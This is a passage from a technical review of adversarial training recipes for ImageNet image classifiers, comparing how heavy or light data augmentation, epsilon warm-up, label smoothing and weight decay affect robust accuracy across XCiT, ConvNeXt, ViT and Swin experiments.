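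This explanation fits the result on full ImageNet better than a general lack of capacity does. The large XCiT also gives it some support. Its robust accuracy rose by 3.82 points when its training attack had two steps instead of one, so weak attacks can lower robust accuracy by several points even without heavy augmentation.

### Problems with the attack measurements

The two versions of XCiT-S12 differed in weight decay (0.05 versus 0.5) as well as augmentation, so heavy augmentation alone may not explain why the attack was weaker.

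Cause and effect could also run the other way. A robust network is one whose loss changes little under small perturbations, and on such a network a single step may come close to the worst case simply because there is less to find. The formula makes this problem worse. Let L₀ be the loss on the unmodified image and L_O the loss under the strong attack, and suppose that the short attack achieves a fraction f of the possible increase. Then

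$$d_k=-(1-f)\,\frac{L_O-L_0}{L_O}$$

The result depends on both f and how much the strong attack raises the loss. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 1.0 on the unmodified image, and a short attack achieves 90% of the strong attack's increase in loss on both. If the strong attack raises the loss to 2.0 on the more robust network and to 4.0 on the other, the results are −0.05 and −0.075 respectively. The short attack looks weaker on the less robust network, although it achieves the same share of the increase on both. Reporting f directly would avoid this.

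If heavy augmentation makes one-step training too weak, more attack steps should help considerably. In the available test, Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem on heavily augmented images, and a second step raised its robust accuracy by only 1.1 points. But this network started from clean initialization, which may have prevented the problem, and one-step attacks had already been effective on ConvNeXt-T with the light recipe.

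A better test would be to train XCiT-S12 at 4/255 with heavy augmentation and two or three attack steps. If robust accuracy rose from 29.36% to nearly 38.78%, weak attacks would explain most of the drop in accuracy. If it barely changed, heavy augmentation would have to be harmful for another reason.

For now, weak attacks are the more plausible explanation for XCiT-S12, and limited capacity is the more plausible one for XCiT-N12. The two explanations may also be related, because a network with limited capacity to resist strong perturbations could lower its training loss by making one-step attacks fail to find them.

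### How far the recipe applies

The main limitation is that the search used only one very small network, XCiT-N12, which has about a ninth as many parameters as XCiT-S12. Heavy augmentation should do the most harm to networks that already underfit. The recommendation also worked well on one larger network, XCiT-S12, but it gave PoolFormer almost no benefit.

All the ImageNet experiments with the light recipe also started from random weights, which Mo and colleagues found to be a poor starting point for transformers on smaller datasets. On ImageNet, a ViT-S with clean initialization and only random cropping reached 39.1% robust accuracy in 50 epochs, while DeiT-S, the same architecture, reached 37.9% after 110 epochs of the light recipe. The runs also differed in the number of attack steps and other settings, but the comparison suggests that better initialization can help as much as the whole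 recipe. When Singh and colleagues retested the light augmentation from clean initialization, it did worse than heavy augmentation for both networks they tried, though only slightly for the ViT.

The schedules were also short, and heavy augmentation might have caught up in runs longer than 110 epochs. Heavy augmentation does not always leave a plain vision transformer with poor robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a publicly available ViT-S trained with the canonical recipe, and Singh and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 39.24%, which is 1.3 points higher than that of DeiT-S with the light recipe. The ViT-S was trained with three attack steps, and the two papers disagree about whether it was trained for 90 or 300 epochs, so its higher score may come from the stronger attack, a longer schedule or both.

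The experiments therefore support light augmentation as the safer choice, but only for a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains for about 100 epochs against a one-step attack.

### Later work on ε warm-up and light augmentation

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) later extended ε warm-up to networks that start from ordinary pre-training, in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They adversarially fine-tuned six pre-trained networks on five smaller datasets. With a fixed radius, the networks often took many epochs to start learning the new task. At 4/255, clean accuracy first rose above 5% after about 10 epochs on Caltech, 25 on a car dataset and more than 30 on an aircraft dataset. Longer delays went with lower final clean accuracy.

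Their schedule begins with ordinary fine-tuning, at a radius of zero, and then raises the radius linearly to its target. The light recipe has no attack-free period. With a target radius of 4/255, the new schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. Robust accuracy at that radius rose in 21 and fell in 9. For a Swin network on the aircraft dataset it rose from 4.8% to 32.0%, but for a ConvNeXt on a dataset of dog breeds it fell from 31.6% to 26.3%. Robust accuracy fell mostly where training with a fixed radius already worked well, perhaps because the schedule leaves fewer epochs at the full radius.

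Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a measure that averages accuracy over all radii from zero to the target, and their schedule improved it in every case at 4/255. The average includes clean accuracy as well as accuracy at the target radius, so it can rise even when robust accuracy falls.

These results cast some doubt on the original explanation for ε warm-up. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that warm-up helps transformers because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images, and cited earlier work that found little benefit for ResNets. But Ngnawé and colleagues also saw large gains from warm-up for a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt in cases where training with a fixed radius failed. Gradually increasing the radius may help any network for which the full attack is too difficult at the start of training.

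Light augmentation is also still used, though not always with the rest of the recipe. *S2O* (2026), which tests a training method based on statistics of the network's weights, uses only random crops and flips in its transformer experiments. These experiments take networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and train them adversarially on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette for 40 epochs. All the runs use the same augmentation, so they don't show whether heavy augmentation would have worked better.

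## Experiments in which heavy augmentation raises ImageNet robustness

Debenedetti and colleagues found that heavy augmentation did harm when networks started from random weights and trained for 110 epochs, mostly against a one-step attack. In 2023, two other groups found that it made some networks much more robust under different conditions. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin transformer for 300 epochs against a three-step attack. Singh and colleagues trained six small networks for only 50 epochs, but started them from a clean initialization.

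### RandAugment and MixUp on Swin-S

Liu and colleagues ran their experiment as part of ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet classifiers. They adversarially trained Swin-S at 4/255 with neither RandAugment nor MixUp, with RandAugment alone, and with both. All three runs used no label smoothing, weight averaging or weight decay.

| Swin-S trained with | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
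|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.9% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| RandAugment and MixUp | 76.4% | 60.4% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

Most of the improvement came from MixUp, which raised robust accuracy by 5.2 points and clean accuracy by 1.9. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose by almost as much, so the gain does not depend on which attack is used.

Higher clean accuracy explains only part of this gain. When Swin-S was trained with RandAugment alone, 67% of the images it classified correctly withstood AutoAttack, and adding MixUp raised this share to 72%. For XCiT-S12, the share fell from 54% with light augmentation to 41% with heavy augmentation.

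The gain also came without weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues had found that CutMix improved on simple cropping only when they averaged the weights.

The evidence for RandAugment is much weaker, because its gain is small and Liu and colleagues tested on only 1,000 validation images. If, on 100 of these images, exactly one of two networks withstands the attack, the standard error of the difference between the networks is about √100 = 10 images, or 1 point. RandAugment's gain of 1.0 point is therefore about one standard error, while MixUp's is about five. This calculation ignores variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one result per setting.

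Liu and colleagues tested MixUp only on top of RandAugment, so their experiment cannot show how well MixUp works alone or whether RandAugment still helps when MixUp is used.

### What the Swin-S baseline contained

It is unclear how weak the augmentation in the first run was. Liu and colleagues include color jitter and Random Erasing in their general training settings and report changing only one type of component at a time, so the first run may already have used both.

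They also describe cropping the images at the center before augmentation, and they don't mention random cropping or flips. This description may apply only to test images. If it also applied to training, the baseline was unusually weak, and MixUp would have had more room to improve it.

A separately trained Swin-S suggests that Liu and colleagues' baseline was reasonable. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this public model, which was trained for 300 epochs with their light augmentation plus a form of color noise. It reached 73.41% clean and 46.76% robust accuracy on the RobustBench images. Liu and colleagues' baseline scored 1.9 points higher in robust accuracy, but their test images seem to be easier by a similar amount.

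Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack on public models, including two versions of the larger Swin-B, using the same test images. The Swin-B trained with light augmentation scored 48.10%, and the one that Liu and colleagues trained with heavy augmentation scored 56.16%. The augmentation probably accounts for only part of this 8-point difference. Liu and colleagues also used label smoothing and weight averaging for their Swin-B, and papers give the other model's training length as either 90 or 300 epochs.

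It is also uncertain whether Liu and colleagues used CutMix. Their paper defines MixUp with its usual formula and never mentions CutMix, which suggests they did not use it. However, they based their settings on the original Swin recipe, which includes CutMix, and their code uses timm, where the same component handles both methods. The code's documentation, THU-ML's *Robust Training for Image Classification*, does not settle the question because the augmentation settings are in separate configuration files. The 5.2 points may therefore come from MixUp alone or from MixUp and CutMix together.

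### Heavy augmentation without a clean start

Swin-S started from random weights, so heavy augmentation does not always require clean initialization. Liu and colleagues say they used their 300-epoch schedule for networks without pre-trained weights, and they list these Swin-S runs as having no pre-training.

Other networks also trained successfully with these settings. ViT-S reached 43.7% robust accuracy on the 1,000 images, ConvNeXt-S 54.3% and ConvNeXt-B 56.8%. The ConvNeXt results are surprising because the smaller ConvNeXt-T had collapsed with heavy augmentation and random starting weights.

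A longer learning-rate warm-up cannot explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues used a warm-up of only five epochs, compared with ten in the ConvNeXt-T run that collapsed. Debenedetti and colleagues had suspected that a five-epoch warm-up caused DeiT-S to collapse, yet ViT-S, which has the same architecture, trained with one without collapsing. Other possible explanations are the zero weight decay, the larger ConvNeXt models and the apparent absence of CutMix. Liu and colleagues did vary the weight decay of Swin-S, which also trained without collapsing at 0.05. But none of the three groups reports repeating a collapsed ConvNeXt run with only one of these conditions changed.

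Liu and colleagues also compared different starting weights, this time using RandAugment, MixUp, label smoothing and weight averaging together. The starting weights included ones from SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, and CLIP, which trains one to match images with their captions.

| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
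| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 42.8% |

The ImageNet-21k weights saved training time but did not improve final robustness. After 100 epochs, the network that started from them was about as robust as the one trained from random weights for the full schedule. This fits Singh and colleagues' view that clean initialization helps mainly in the early stages, so it may matter a great deal in a 50-epoch run but very little in a 300-epoch run. Starting from CLIP weights, however, lowered robust accuracy by 6.9 points.

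### Six small networks with clean initialization

Singh and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-T, an isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S, each with and without a ConvStem. All six networks have 22 to 29 million parameters and started from clean initialization, which had already raised their robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points. The networks trained for 50 epochs against two-step APGD, with a weight decay of 0.05 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.001 in epoch 10.

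The baseline used only random cropping. The heavy version used RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing together.

| Network | Clean accuracy, basic → heavy | Robust accuracy, basic → heavy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% → 71.0% | 41.6% → 46.5% | +4.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 69.1% → 69.1% | 42.2% → 47.5% | +5.3 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 68.0% → 64.5% | 38.9% → 38.5% | −0.4 |
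| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 69.5% → 69.5% | 41.8% → 42.1% | +0.3 |
| ViT-S | 66.8% → 65.2% | 39.1% → 39.2% | +0.1 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 71.2% → 69.9% | 44.3% → 44.0% | −0.3 |

The two versions of ConvNeXt-T gained about 5 points of robust accuracy, while the four isotropic networks changed by at most 0.4 points, or 20 of the 5,000 test images. Heavy augmentation also lowered the clean accuracy of three isotropic networks by 1.3 to 3.5 points. For those three, 50 epochs of heavy augmentation was worse overall than random cropping.

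The heavy version may also have differed from the baseline in label smoothing and weight averaging. Singh and colleagues list both as general settings and again as part of the heavy recipe, so it is unclear whether the baseline had them. Any difference probably matters little, because they found neither had much effect on robustness.

The share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) rose with heavy augmentation in all six cases, though only slightly for the isotropic networks. It rose from 61% to 69% for ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, from 57% to 60% for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S without a ConvStem, and from 59% to 60% for ViT-S without one. For the isotropic networks, a drop in clean accuracy roughly cancelled this gain. XCiT-N12 showed a similar trade-off on 100 classes, but its clean accuracy fell much more.

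### Attention and resolution

ConvNeXt-T and Swin-S both gained from heavy augmentation, and both lower their resolution in stages, unlike the isotropic networks. Attention does not explain the gains, because Swin-S uses it and ConvNeXt-T does not. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S also has no attention, and it did not benefit.

| | Resolution falls in stages | One resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | ConvNeXt-T: +4.9 | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S: −0.4 |
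| Attention | Swin-S: +6.2 | ViT-S: +0.1 |

The Swin-S figure is for RandAugment and MixUp combined. It comes from a run six times as long, so the table does not separate the effects of architecture and training length for the attention networks. The two ConvNeXt networks make a cleaner comparison because they were trained the same way.

PoolFormer-M12 is an exception, although it also lowers its resolution in stages. In the experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues, it did slightly better with light augmentation and ε warm-up than with the canonical recipe. It started from random weights and trained against a one-step attack, and those conditions may have canceled any advantage from its architecture.

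Singh and colleagues think that isotropic networks need longer training before heavy augmentation helps them. The lower clean accuracy of these networks is consistent with this explanation, since it suggests that they had not yet learned to classify the harder images. If Singh and colleagues are right, heavy augmentation helps ConvNeXt-T in short runs because that network is easier to train, not because it resists attacks differently.

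### Comparing basic, light and heavy augmentation

Random cropping is a weaker baseline than the light augmentation that Debenedetti and colleagues recommended. Singh and colleagues therefore trained two networks with an intermediate level of augmentation, 3-Aug, which adds horizontal flips and color jitter to random cropping. Both networks started from clean initialization and trained for 50 epochs.

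| Network | Measure | Basic | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Clean accuracy | 69.1% | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Robust accuracy | 42.2% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Clean accuracy | 71.2% | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Robust accuracy | 44.3% | 43.6% | 44.0% |

For ConvNeXt-T, flips and color jitter alone gave 3.1 of the 5.3 points. Going from this light augmentation to heavy augmentation added the other 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The 2.2-point gain is fairer to compare with the 9.42 points that XCiT-S12 lost, because Debenedetti and colleagues also used light augmentation as their baseline. Some of the standard ConvNeXt-T's 4.9-point gain probably also comes from flips and color jitter.

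The 2.2-point difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. If exactly one of the two networks withstood the attack on 500 of the 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 22 images, or 0.45 points. By the same calculation, the differences of 0.3 to 0.7 points for ViT-S could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues kept heavy augmentation for ViT-S because it was only marginally worse than random cropping.

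Singh and colleagues' light augmentation may also have been milder than the original light recipe, which resizes a random region that can be as small as 8% of the photograph. They mention only random cropping. If their crops varied less, the original light augmentation might have narrowed the gap for ConvNeXt-T further.

### The one-step control

The light recipe used a one-step attack and Singh and colleagues normally used two steps, so heavy augmentation might have worked because of the stronger attack. To check this, they trained ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem again using one-step APGD, keeping the same initialization, augmentation and 50 epochs. Robust accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 47.5% for two steps, and clean accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 69.1%.

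The network trained with heavy augmentation and one attack step was more robust than the same network trained with two steps and either basic (42.2%) or light (45.3%) augmentation. Heavy augmentation can therefore work with a one-step attack if the network gets ordinary training first, at least for this architecture. Not counting that ordinary training, the run took 100 passes per image, less than half as many as the light recipe.

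Weak training attacks could still explain the result for XCiT-S12, because Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test on an isotropic network or from random weights. They also did not train with a one-step attack and light augmentation, so the gain from heavy augmentation under that attack is unknown.

### Attacks not used in training

A network trained against one kind of perturbation can remain vulnerable to others. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested their networks with two other limits on the attacker:

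- ℓ2 attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, here to 2.
- ℓ1 attacks limit the sum of all changes to the color values, here to 75.

Both limits assume color values between 0 and 1. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 would produce a total change with a Euclidean length of about 6.1 and a sum of about 2,361. These attacks make a smaller total change, but they can concentrate it on a few pixels. Under the ℓ1 limit, for example, an attacker could change 75 of the 150,528 values from 0 to 1.

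| Network | ℓ2 accuracy, basic → heavy | ℓ1 accuracy, basic → heavy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 42.4% → 38.1% | 18.9% → 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 42.4% → 47.8% | 19.7% → 24.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.3% → 36.5% | 17.0% → 17.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 46.2% → 47.2% | 26.9% → 28.9% |
| ViT-S | 34.5% → 37.3% | 12.6% → 16.2% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 47.1% → 47.1% | 23.2% → 25.9% |

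Heavy augmentation raised ℓ1 accuracy for five of the six networks, including all four isotropic ones. ℓ2 accuracy rose for three networks, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Heavy augmentation therefore somewhat helped isotropic networks, even where it did not help against the attack used in training.

The standard ConvNeXt-T became more robust to the training attack but less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Adding a ConvStem reversed this, but Singh and colleagues could not explain why the stem so strongly affects robustness to attacks not used in training. The ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe was also more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, at 45.32% and 21.76%, although its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 2.1 points lower. Initialization, weight decay and training length also differed between the two networks, so the comparison does not show that light augmentation caused the improvement.

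In the comparison of three augmentation levels, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem reached an ℓ1 accuracy of 19.7% with basic augmentation, 19.6% with light and 24.6% with heavy. ViT-S with a ConvStem reached 23.2%, 23.4% and 25.9%. Flips and color jitter made almost no difference, so the gain came from the components added at the heavy level. CutMix and Random Erasing may help because, like ℓ1 attacks, they make large changes to part of an image, but Singh and colleagues did not test the components separately.

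Networks trained with heavy augmentation also adapted well to a larger radius. After another 25 epochs at 8/255, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem had 29.6% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 25.0% for the XCiT-S12 that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 with the light recipe. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned their network on smaller datasets. It scored 50.89% on Oxford Flowers, compared with 47.91% for XCiT-S12, and the two networks were within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The architectures and starting points differed, so these results show only that heavy augmentation does not prevent good transfer.

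### Separating RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix

The Swin-S experiment seems to be the only one that reports the separate effects of RandAugment and MixUp on all of ImageNet. Singh and colleagues always used the heavy components together and considered a full ablation beyond the scope of their paper. They also left open whether an intermediate or entirely different mixture would work better.

Results that isolate the effect of MixUp conflict so far. Adding MixUp to RandAugment raised the robust accuracy of Swin-S by 5.2 points, but in the 100-class search of Debenedetti and colleagues, the same addition lowered that of XCiT-N12 from 37.64% to 36.74%. Swin-S has about 16 times as many parameters as XCiT-N12 and trained for 300 epochs on the full dataset, so MixUp could be useful in general but too difficult for a very small network. No result isolates the effect of CutMix on the full dataset,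 although it was the most harmful of the four methods on the subset along with RandAugment.

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have filled this gap for ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) has the closest recent ablation, on images that record many wavelengths of light at every pixel. It first restricted RandAugment to one distortion at a time, then gradually enlarged the set. Robustness improved steadily as the set grew, and no single distortion accounted for the benefit. This agrees with the CIFAR evidence that variety matters, but hyperspectral images differ so much from photographs that other distortions may work best on ImageNet.

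Some researchers still leave out parts of the heavy recipe without testing them. *The Shape of Events* (2026) studies networks that learn from other networks trained on different kinds of images. Its adversarial training omits RandAugment and Random Erasing "to avoid interference with PGD noise". But when the attack comes after the augmentation, neither method can overwrite the perturbation, so any interference would have to come from the harder training images.

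*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) increased the largest adversarially trained networks from about 200 million parameters to 1 billion. The 2023 accuracies are therefore no longer records, but the comparisons of augmentation from that year remain the most direct evidence for networks of ordinary size.

### How the conditions differed

The main experiments differ in almost every setting that could affect how much heavy augmentation helps. The column for Debenedetti and colleagues describes their comparison of augmentations on the full dataset. They raised the weight decay to 0.5 only after this comparison.

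| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | XCiT-S12 | Six versions of ConvNeXt and ViT | Swin-S |
| Initialization | Random | Clean | Random |
| Attack steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Epochs | 110 | 50 | 300 |
| Passes per image | 220 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 5 epochs |
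| ε warm-up | 10 epochs | None reported | None reported |
| Baseline | Light | Basic; also light for two networks | No RandAugment or MixUp |
| Effect of the heavier augmentation on robust accuracy | −9.42 | +4.9 and +5.3 for ConvNeXt-T; −0.4 to +0.3 for isotropic networks | +6.2 |

No single training setting in the table explains the loss for XCiT-S12. Its weight decay was the same as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, whose training was even shorter. Their control run shows that heavy augmentation can work with one attack step, and the Swin-S result shows that it can work from random weights. A combination of settings could still be harmful. XCiT-S12 was trained from random weights in a fairly short run against a weak attack, whereas ConvNeXt-T started from weights trained on clean images and Swin-S had a long run with a stronger attack.

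Architecture probably accounts for part of the difference. XCiT works at one resolution after its convolutional stem, like the networks that gained almost nothing from heavy augmentation in 50 epochs. If XCiT-S12 behaved like them after a clean start, heavy augmentation would have almost no effect on it, so its architecture could explain why it did not gain several points, but not why it lost 9.42 points.

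Singh and colleagues wanted to include XCiT and Swin but did not have the computing budget. The most direct test would be to train XCiT-S12 from clean initialization twice, once with light augmentation and once with heavy. If the loss disappeared, the random starting weights would be the likely cause. If most of it remained, the cause would more likely be something specific to XCiT or to its one-step training.

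## Label smoothing, weight decay and weight averaging on ImageNet

Training recipes with heavy augmentation usually include label smoothing, weight decay and weight averaging, which also limit overfitting. On CIFAR-10, all three can raise robust accuracy. In the published ImageNet tests, label smoothing and weight averaging changed robust accuracy by at most half a point. Raising the weight decay tenfold increased it by 3 points in one recipe and lowered it by 20 in another.

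### Label smoothing

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed CIFAR-10 results. Pang, Yang and colleagues had noticed that basic settings were inconsistent across published methods. They trained each network for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy against ten-step PGD, so any gain from label smoothing is in addition to the gain from early stopping.

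On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues varied the label smoothing coefficient in 50-epoch runs with clean initialization and heavy augmentation. Liu and colleagues added label smoothing to a 300-epoch Swin-S run that already used RandAugment and MixUp. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network | No smoothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
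| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.51% | 48.76% | 49.20% | 49.24% | 48.83% |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.19% | 52.74% | 53.00% | 52.70% | 52.71% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem, ImageNet | 44.0% | 44.0% | 44.2% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, ImageNet | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.3% | – | – |
| Swin-S, ImageNet | 54.9% | 55.4% | – | – | – |

At the usual coefficient of 0.1, the gains were 0.25 and 0.55 points on CIFAR-10 and 0, 0.1 and 0.5 points on ImageNet, so the results on the two datasets differ little. Chance could explain all the ImageNet differences. The 0.5 points for Swin-S correspond to 5 of 1,000 test images, and the largest change for the other two networks corresponds to 10 of 5,000.

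Accuracy against PGD overstates the benefit of label smoothing. For WRN-34-10, a coefficient of 0.4 raised accuracy against PGD by 1.03 points but accuracy against AutoAttack by only 0.52. Swin-S gained 1.1 points against PGD and 0.5 against AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues warn that smoothing may cause gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network harder to fool. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise reports that robustness from label smoothing fails against attacks with larger steps, restarts or different starting points.

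Smoothing does not always help on CIFAR-10 either. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) added 500,000 images labeled by another classifier. They expected smoothing to counteract the errors in those labels, but it did not help in any setting they tried.

### Why smoothing may add little to MixUp

Label smoothing could reduce robust overfitting because the loss no longer keeps falling as the network grows more confident on its training images. MixUp already has some of this effect. At α = 0.8, the larger of the two mixed targets averages 0.77, and smoothing by 0.1 lowers it only to 0.69, compared with a drop from 1 to 0.9 without MixUp.

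MixUp and label smoothing are not interchangeable, though, because MixUp leaves a target of zero for the other 998 classes. The network can therefore still lower its loss by pushing their probabilities toward zero, which label smoothing prevents by giving every class a small positive target.

The number of classes may also matter. Wei and colleagues argued that smoothing helps a network keep features that similar classes share, because it leaves those classes some probability. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.1, each wrong class gets a probability of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.0001 on ImageNet. If this mechanism matters, it should be much weaker on ImageNet, with or without MixUp.

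Neither ImageNet study tested label smoothing with light augmentation. Smoothing should help more in that setting if MixUp makes it redundant, but should still help little if the number of classes is responsible.

### Conflicting results for weight decay

Pang and colleagues found that weight decay mattered far more than label smoothing. For WRN-34-10, robust accuracy was 46.43% at a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% at 0.0002 and 52.19% at 0.0005, while clean accuracy stayed near 86%. Networks with less weight decay learned faster but overfitted more. Overfitting explains only part of the difference, because 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when the learning rate dropped before the networks began to overfit.

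Debenedetti and colleagues cited this work when they tuned weight decay for the light recipe. They tried seven values on the 100-class subset with XCiT-N12, and 0.5 gave the best clean accuracy (68.78%) and robust accuracy (42.02%, measured with APGD-CE). The other six gave robust accuracies between 38.66% and 40.88%. They thought full ImageNet might need less decay than the subset, since a larger dataset is harder to overfit, but 0.5 also beat 0.05 on full ImageNet.

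With heavy augmentation, the results were the opposite. The table shows robust accuracy on full ImageNet, and dashes mark values that were not part of the comparison.

| Network and augmentation | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, light | – | – | – | 38.78% | – | 41.78% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem, heavy | – | 44.0% | – | 44.0% | – | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, heavy | – | 47.2% | – | 47.5% | – | 27.5% |
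| Swin-S, RandAugment and MixUp | 55.4% | – | 54.7% | 54.4% | 53.7% | – |

Singh and colleagues write in their main text that varying weight decay around the default had no impact on robustness. Their results support this only for the lower value. At the higher value, 0.5, ViT-S lost 6.8 points and ConvNeXt-T lost 20.

The Swin-S results are less certain. Robust accuracy fell steadily as weight decay increased, but the total drop was 17 of 1,000 images, which is less than two standard errors if the networks differed on about 100 images. The runs give no reason to add weight decay to this recipe, but they are only weak evidence that zero is better than 0.05.

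### Can weight decay replace augmentation?

Both groups that commented on their results gave essentially the same explanation. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that strong weight decay helped because they had removed heavy augmentation. Liu and colleagues suggested that augmentation and modern architectures already prevented enough overfitting, so more decay only made learning harder. If weight decay and augmentation can replace each other, the best decay should fall as augmentation gets stronger, as it does in the table.

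ConvNeXt-T offers the closest comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it with light augmentation, random initialization and a weight decay of 0.5, and it reached 44.4%. The ConvStem version reached only 27.5% with the same decay but heavy augmentation and clean initialization, so a decay of 0.5 does not always harm this architecture.

But the sizes of the losses do not fit the idea that weight decay simply substitutes for augmentation. At a decay of 0.05, heavy augmentation raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem by 5.3 points and slightly lowered that of ViT-S with a ConvStem. ConvNeXt-T therefore seemed to have more room for regularization, yet it lost about three times as much accuracy as ViT-S under the stronger decay.

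Architecture also affects how much weight decay a network can tolerate. PoolFormer-M12 collapsed at a weight decay of 0.5 with light augmentation. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues reduced the decay to a tenth of its usual value when they replaced ReLU with ELU or one of three other activation functions, because the usual value gave much worse results.

### Learning rate and initialization

The same weight decay coefficient can have different effects in different recipes. All three ImageNet groups used AdamW, which updates the weights by

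$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,u$$

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and u the step computed from the gradients. If the gradients did nothing to oppose it, a weight would shrink to 37% of its value in 1/(ηλ) updates. The table converts this to epochs at the peak learning rate.

| | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Epochs at λ = 0.05 | Epochs at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
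| Debenedetti and colleagues | 0.0005 | 512 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | 0.001 | 1,392 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.0005 | 512 | 16 | 1.6 (not tested) |

Singh and colleagues used twice the learning rate of the light recipe, which doubles how much weight decay shrinks the weights at each update, but their larger batches meant fewer updates per epoch. Overall, a decay of 0.5 was about equally strong in both, so the learning rate probably does not explain why this decay helped in one and hurt in the other.

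Clean initialization is a better candidate. With a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a ten-epoch warm-up, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 79% of its starting value by the end of the warm-up at λ = 0.05, and to 10% at λ = 0.5. Gradients would counteract some of this, but strong decay could still erase much of what the network learned in ordinary training before it had learned to resist attacks. Networks that start from random weights don't have this problem because they have no earlier training to erase.

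This could also explain the larger loss for ConvNeXt-T, since Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. They varied weight decay only in runs that combined clean initialization with heavy augmentation, so their experiments cannot show which of the two made a decay of 0.5 harmful. Training length also differed. At λ = 0.05, a 50-epoch run is only about twice as long as the 22 epochs in the table, which may be why lowering the decay further made so little difference.

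The calculation also shows why copying a weight decay coefficient from a smaller experiment is risky. An epoch on the 100-class subset has about a tenth as many updates as one on full ImageNet. If Debenedetti and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate for both, a coefficient of 0.5 on the subset shrinks the weights about as much per epoch as 0.05 does on the full dataset. The search still led to a good value for XCiT-S12, perhaps partly by luck.

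Weight decay coefficients from CIFAR work are even harder to compare because most of that work uses SGD. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, a coefficient of 0.0005 shrinks the weights by about 0.05% per update, as much as a coefficient of 0.5 does in the AdamW runs of Singh and colleagues.

### Effects on the augmentation comparisons

The choice of weight decay does not explain why heavy augmentation hurt XCiT-S12. The 9.42-point drop was measured at a weight decay of 0.05, the value used in the canonical recipe. The gap widens to 12.42 points if light augmentation is run at 0.5, the value that worked best for it. Heavy augmentation might have done better with less decay, but in the other heavy-augmentation runs, going below 0.05 gained at most 1 point.

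The gains from heavy augmentation are less certain. For ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, heavy augmentation beat light augmentation by 2.2 points, apparently with the default weight decay of 0.05 for both. On XCiT-S12, a higher weight decay improved light augmentation by 3.00 points. A similar gain for light augmentation on ConvNeXt-T would reverse the ranking. But that gain might not occur with clean initialization if strong decay erases the starting weights.

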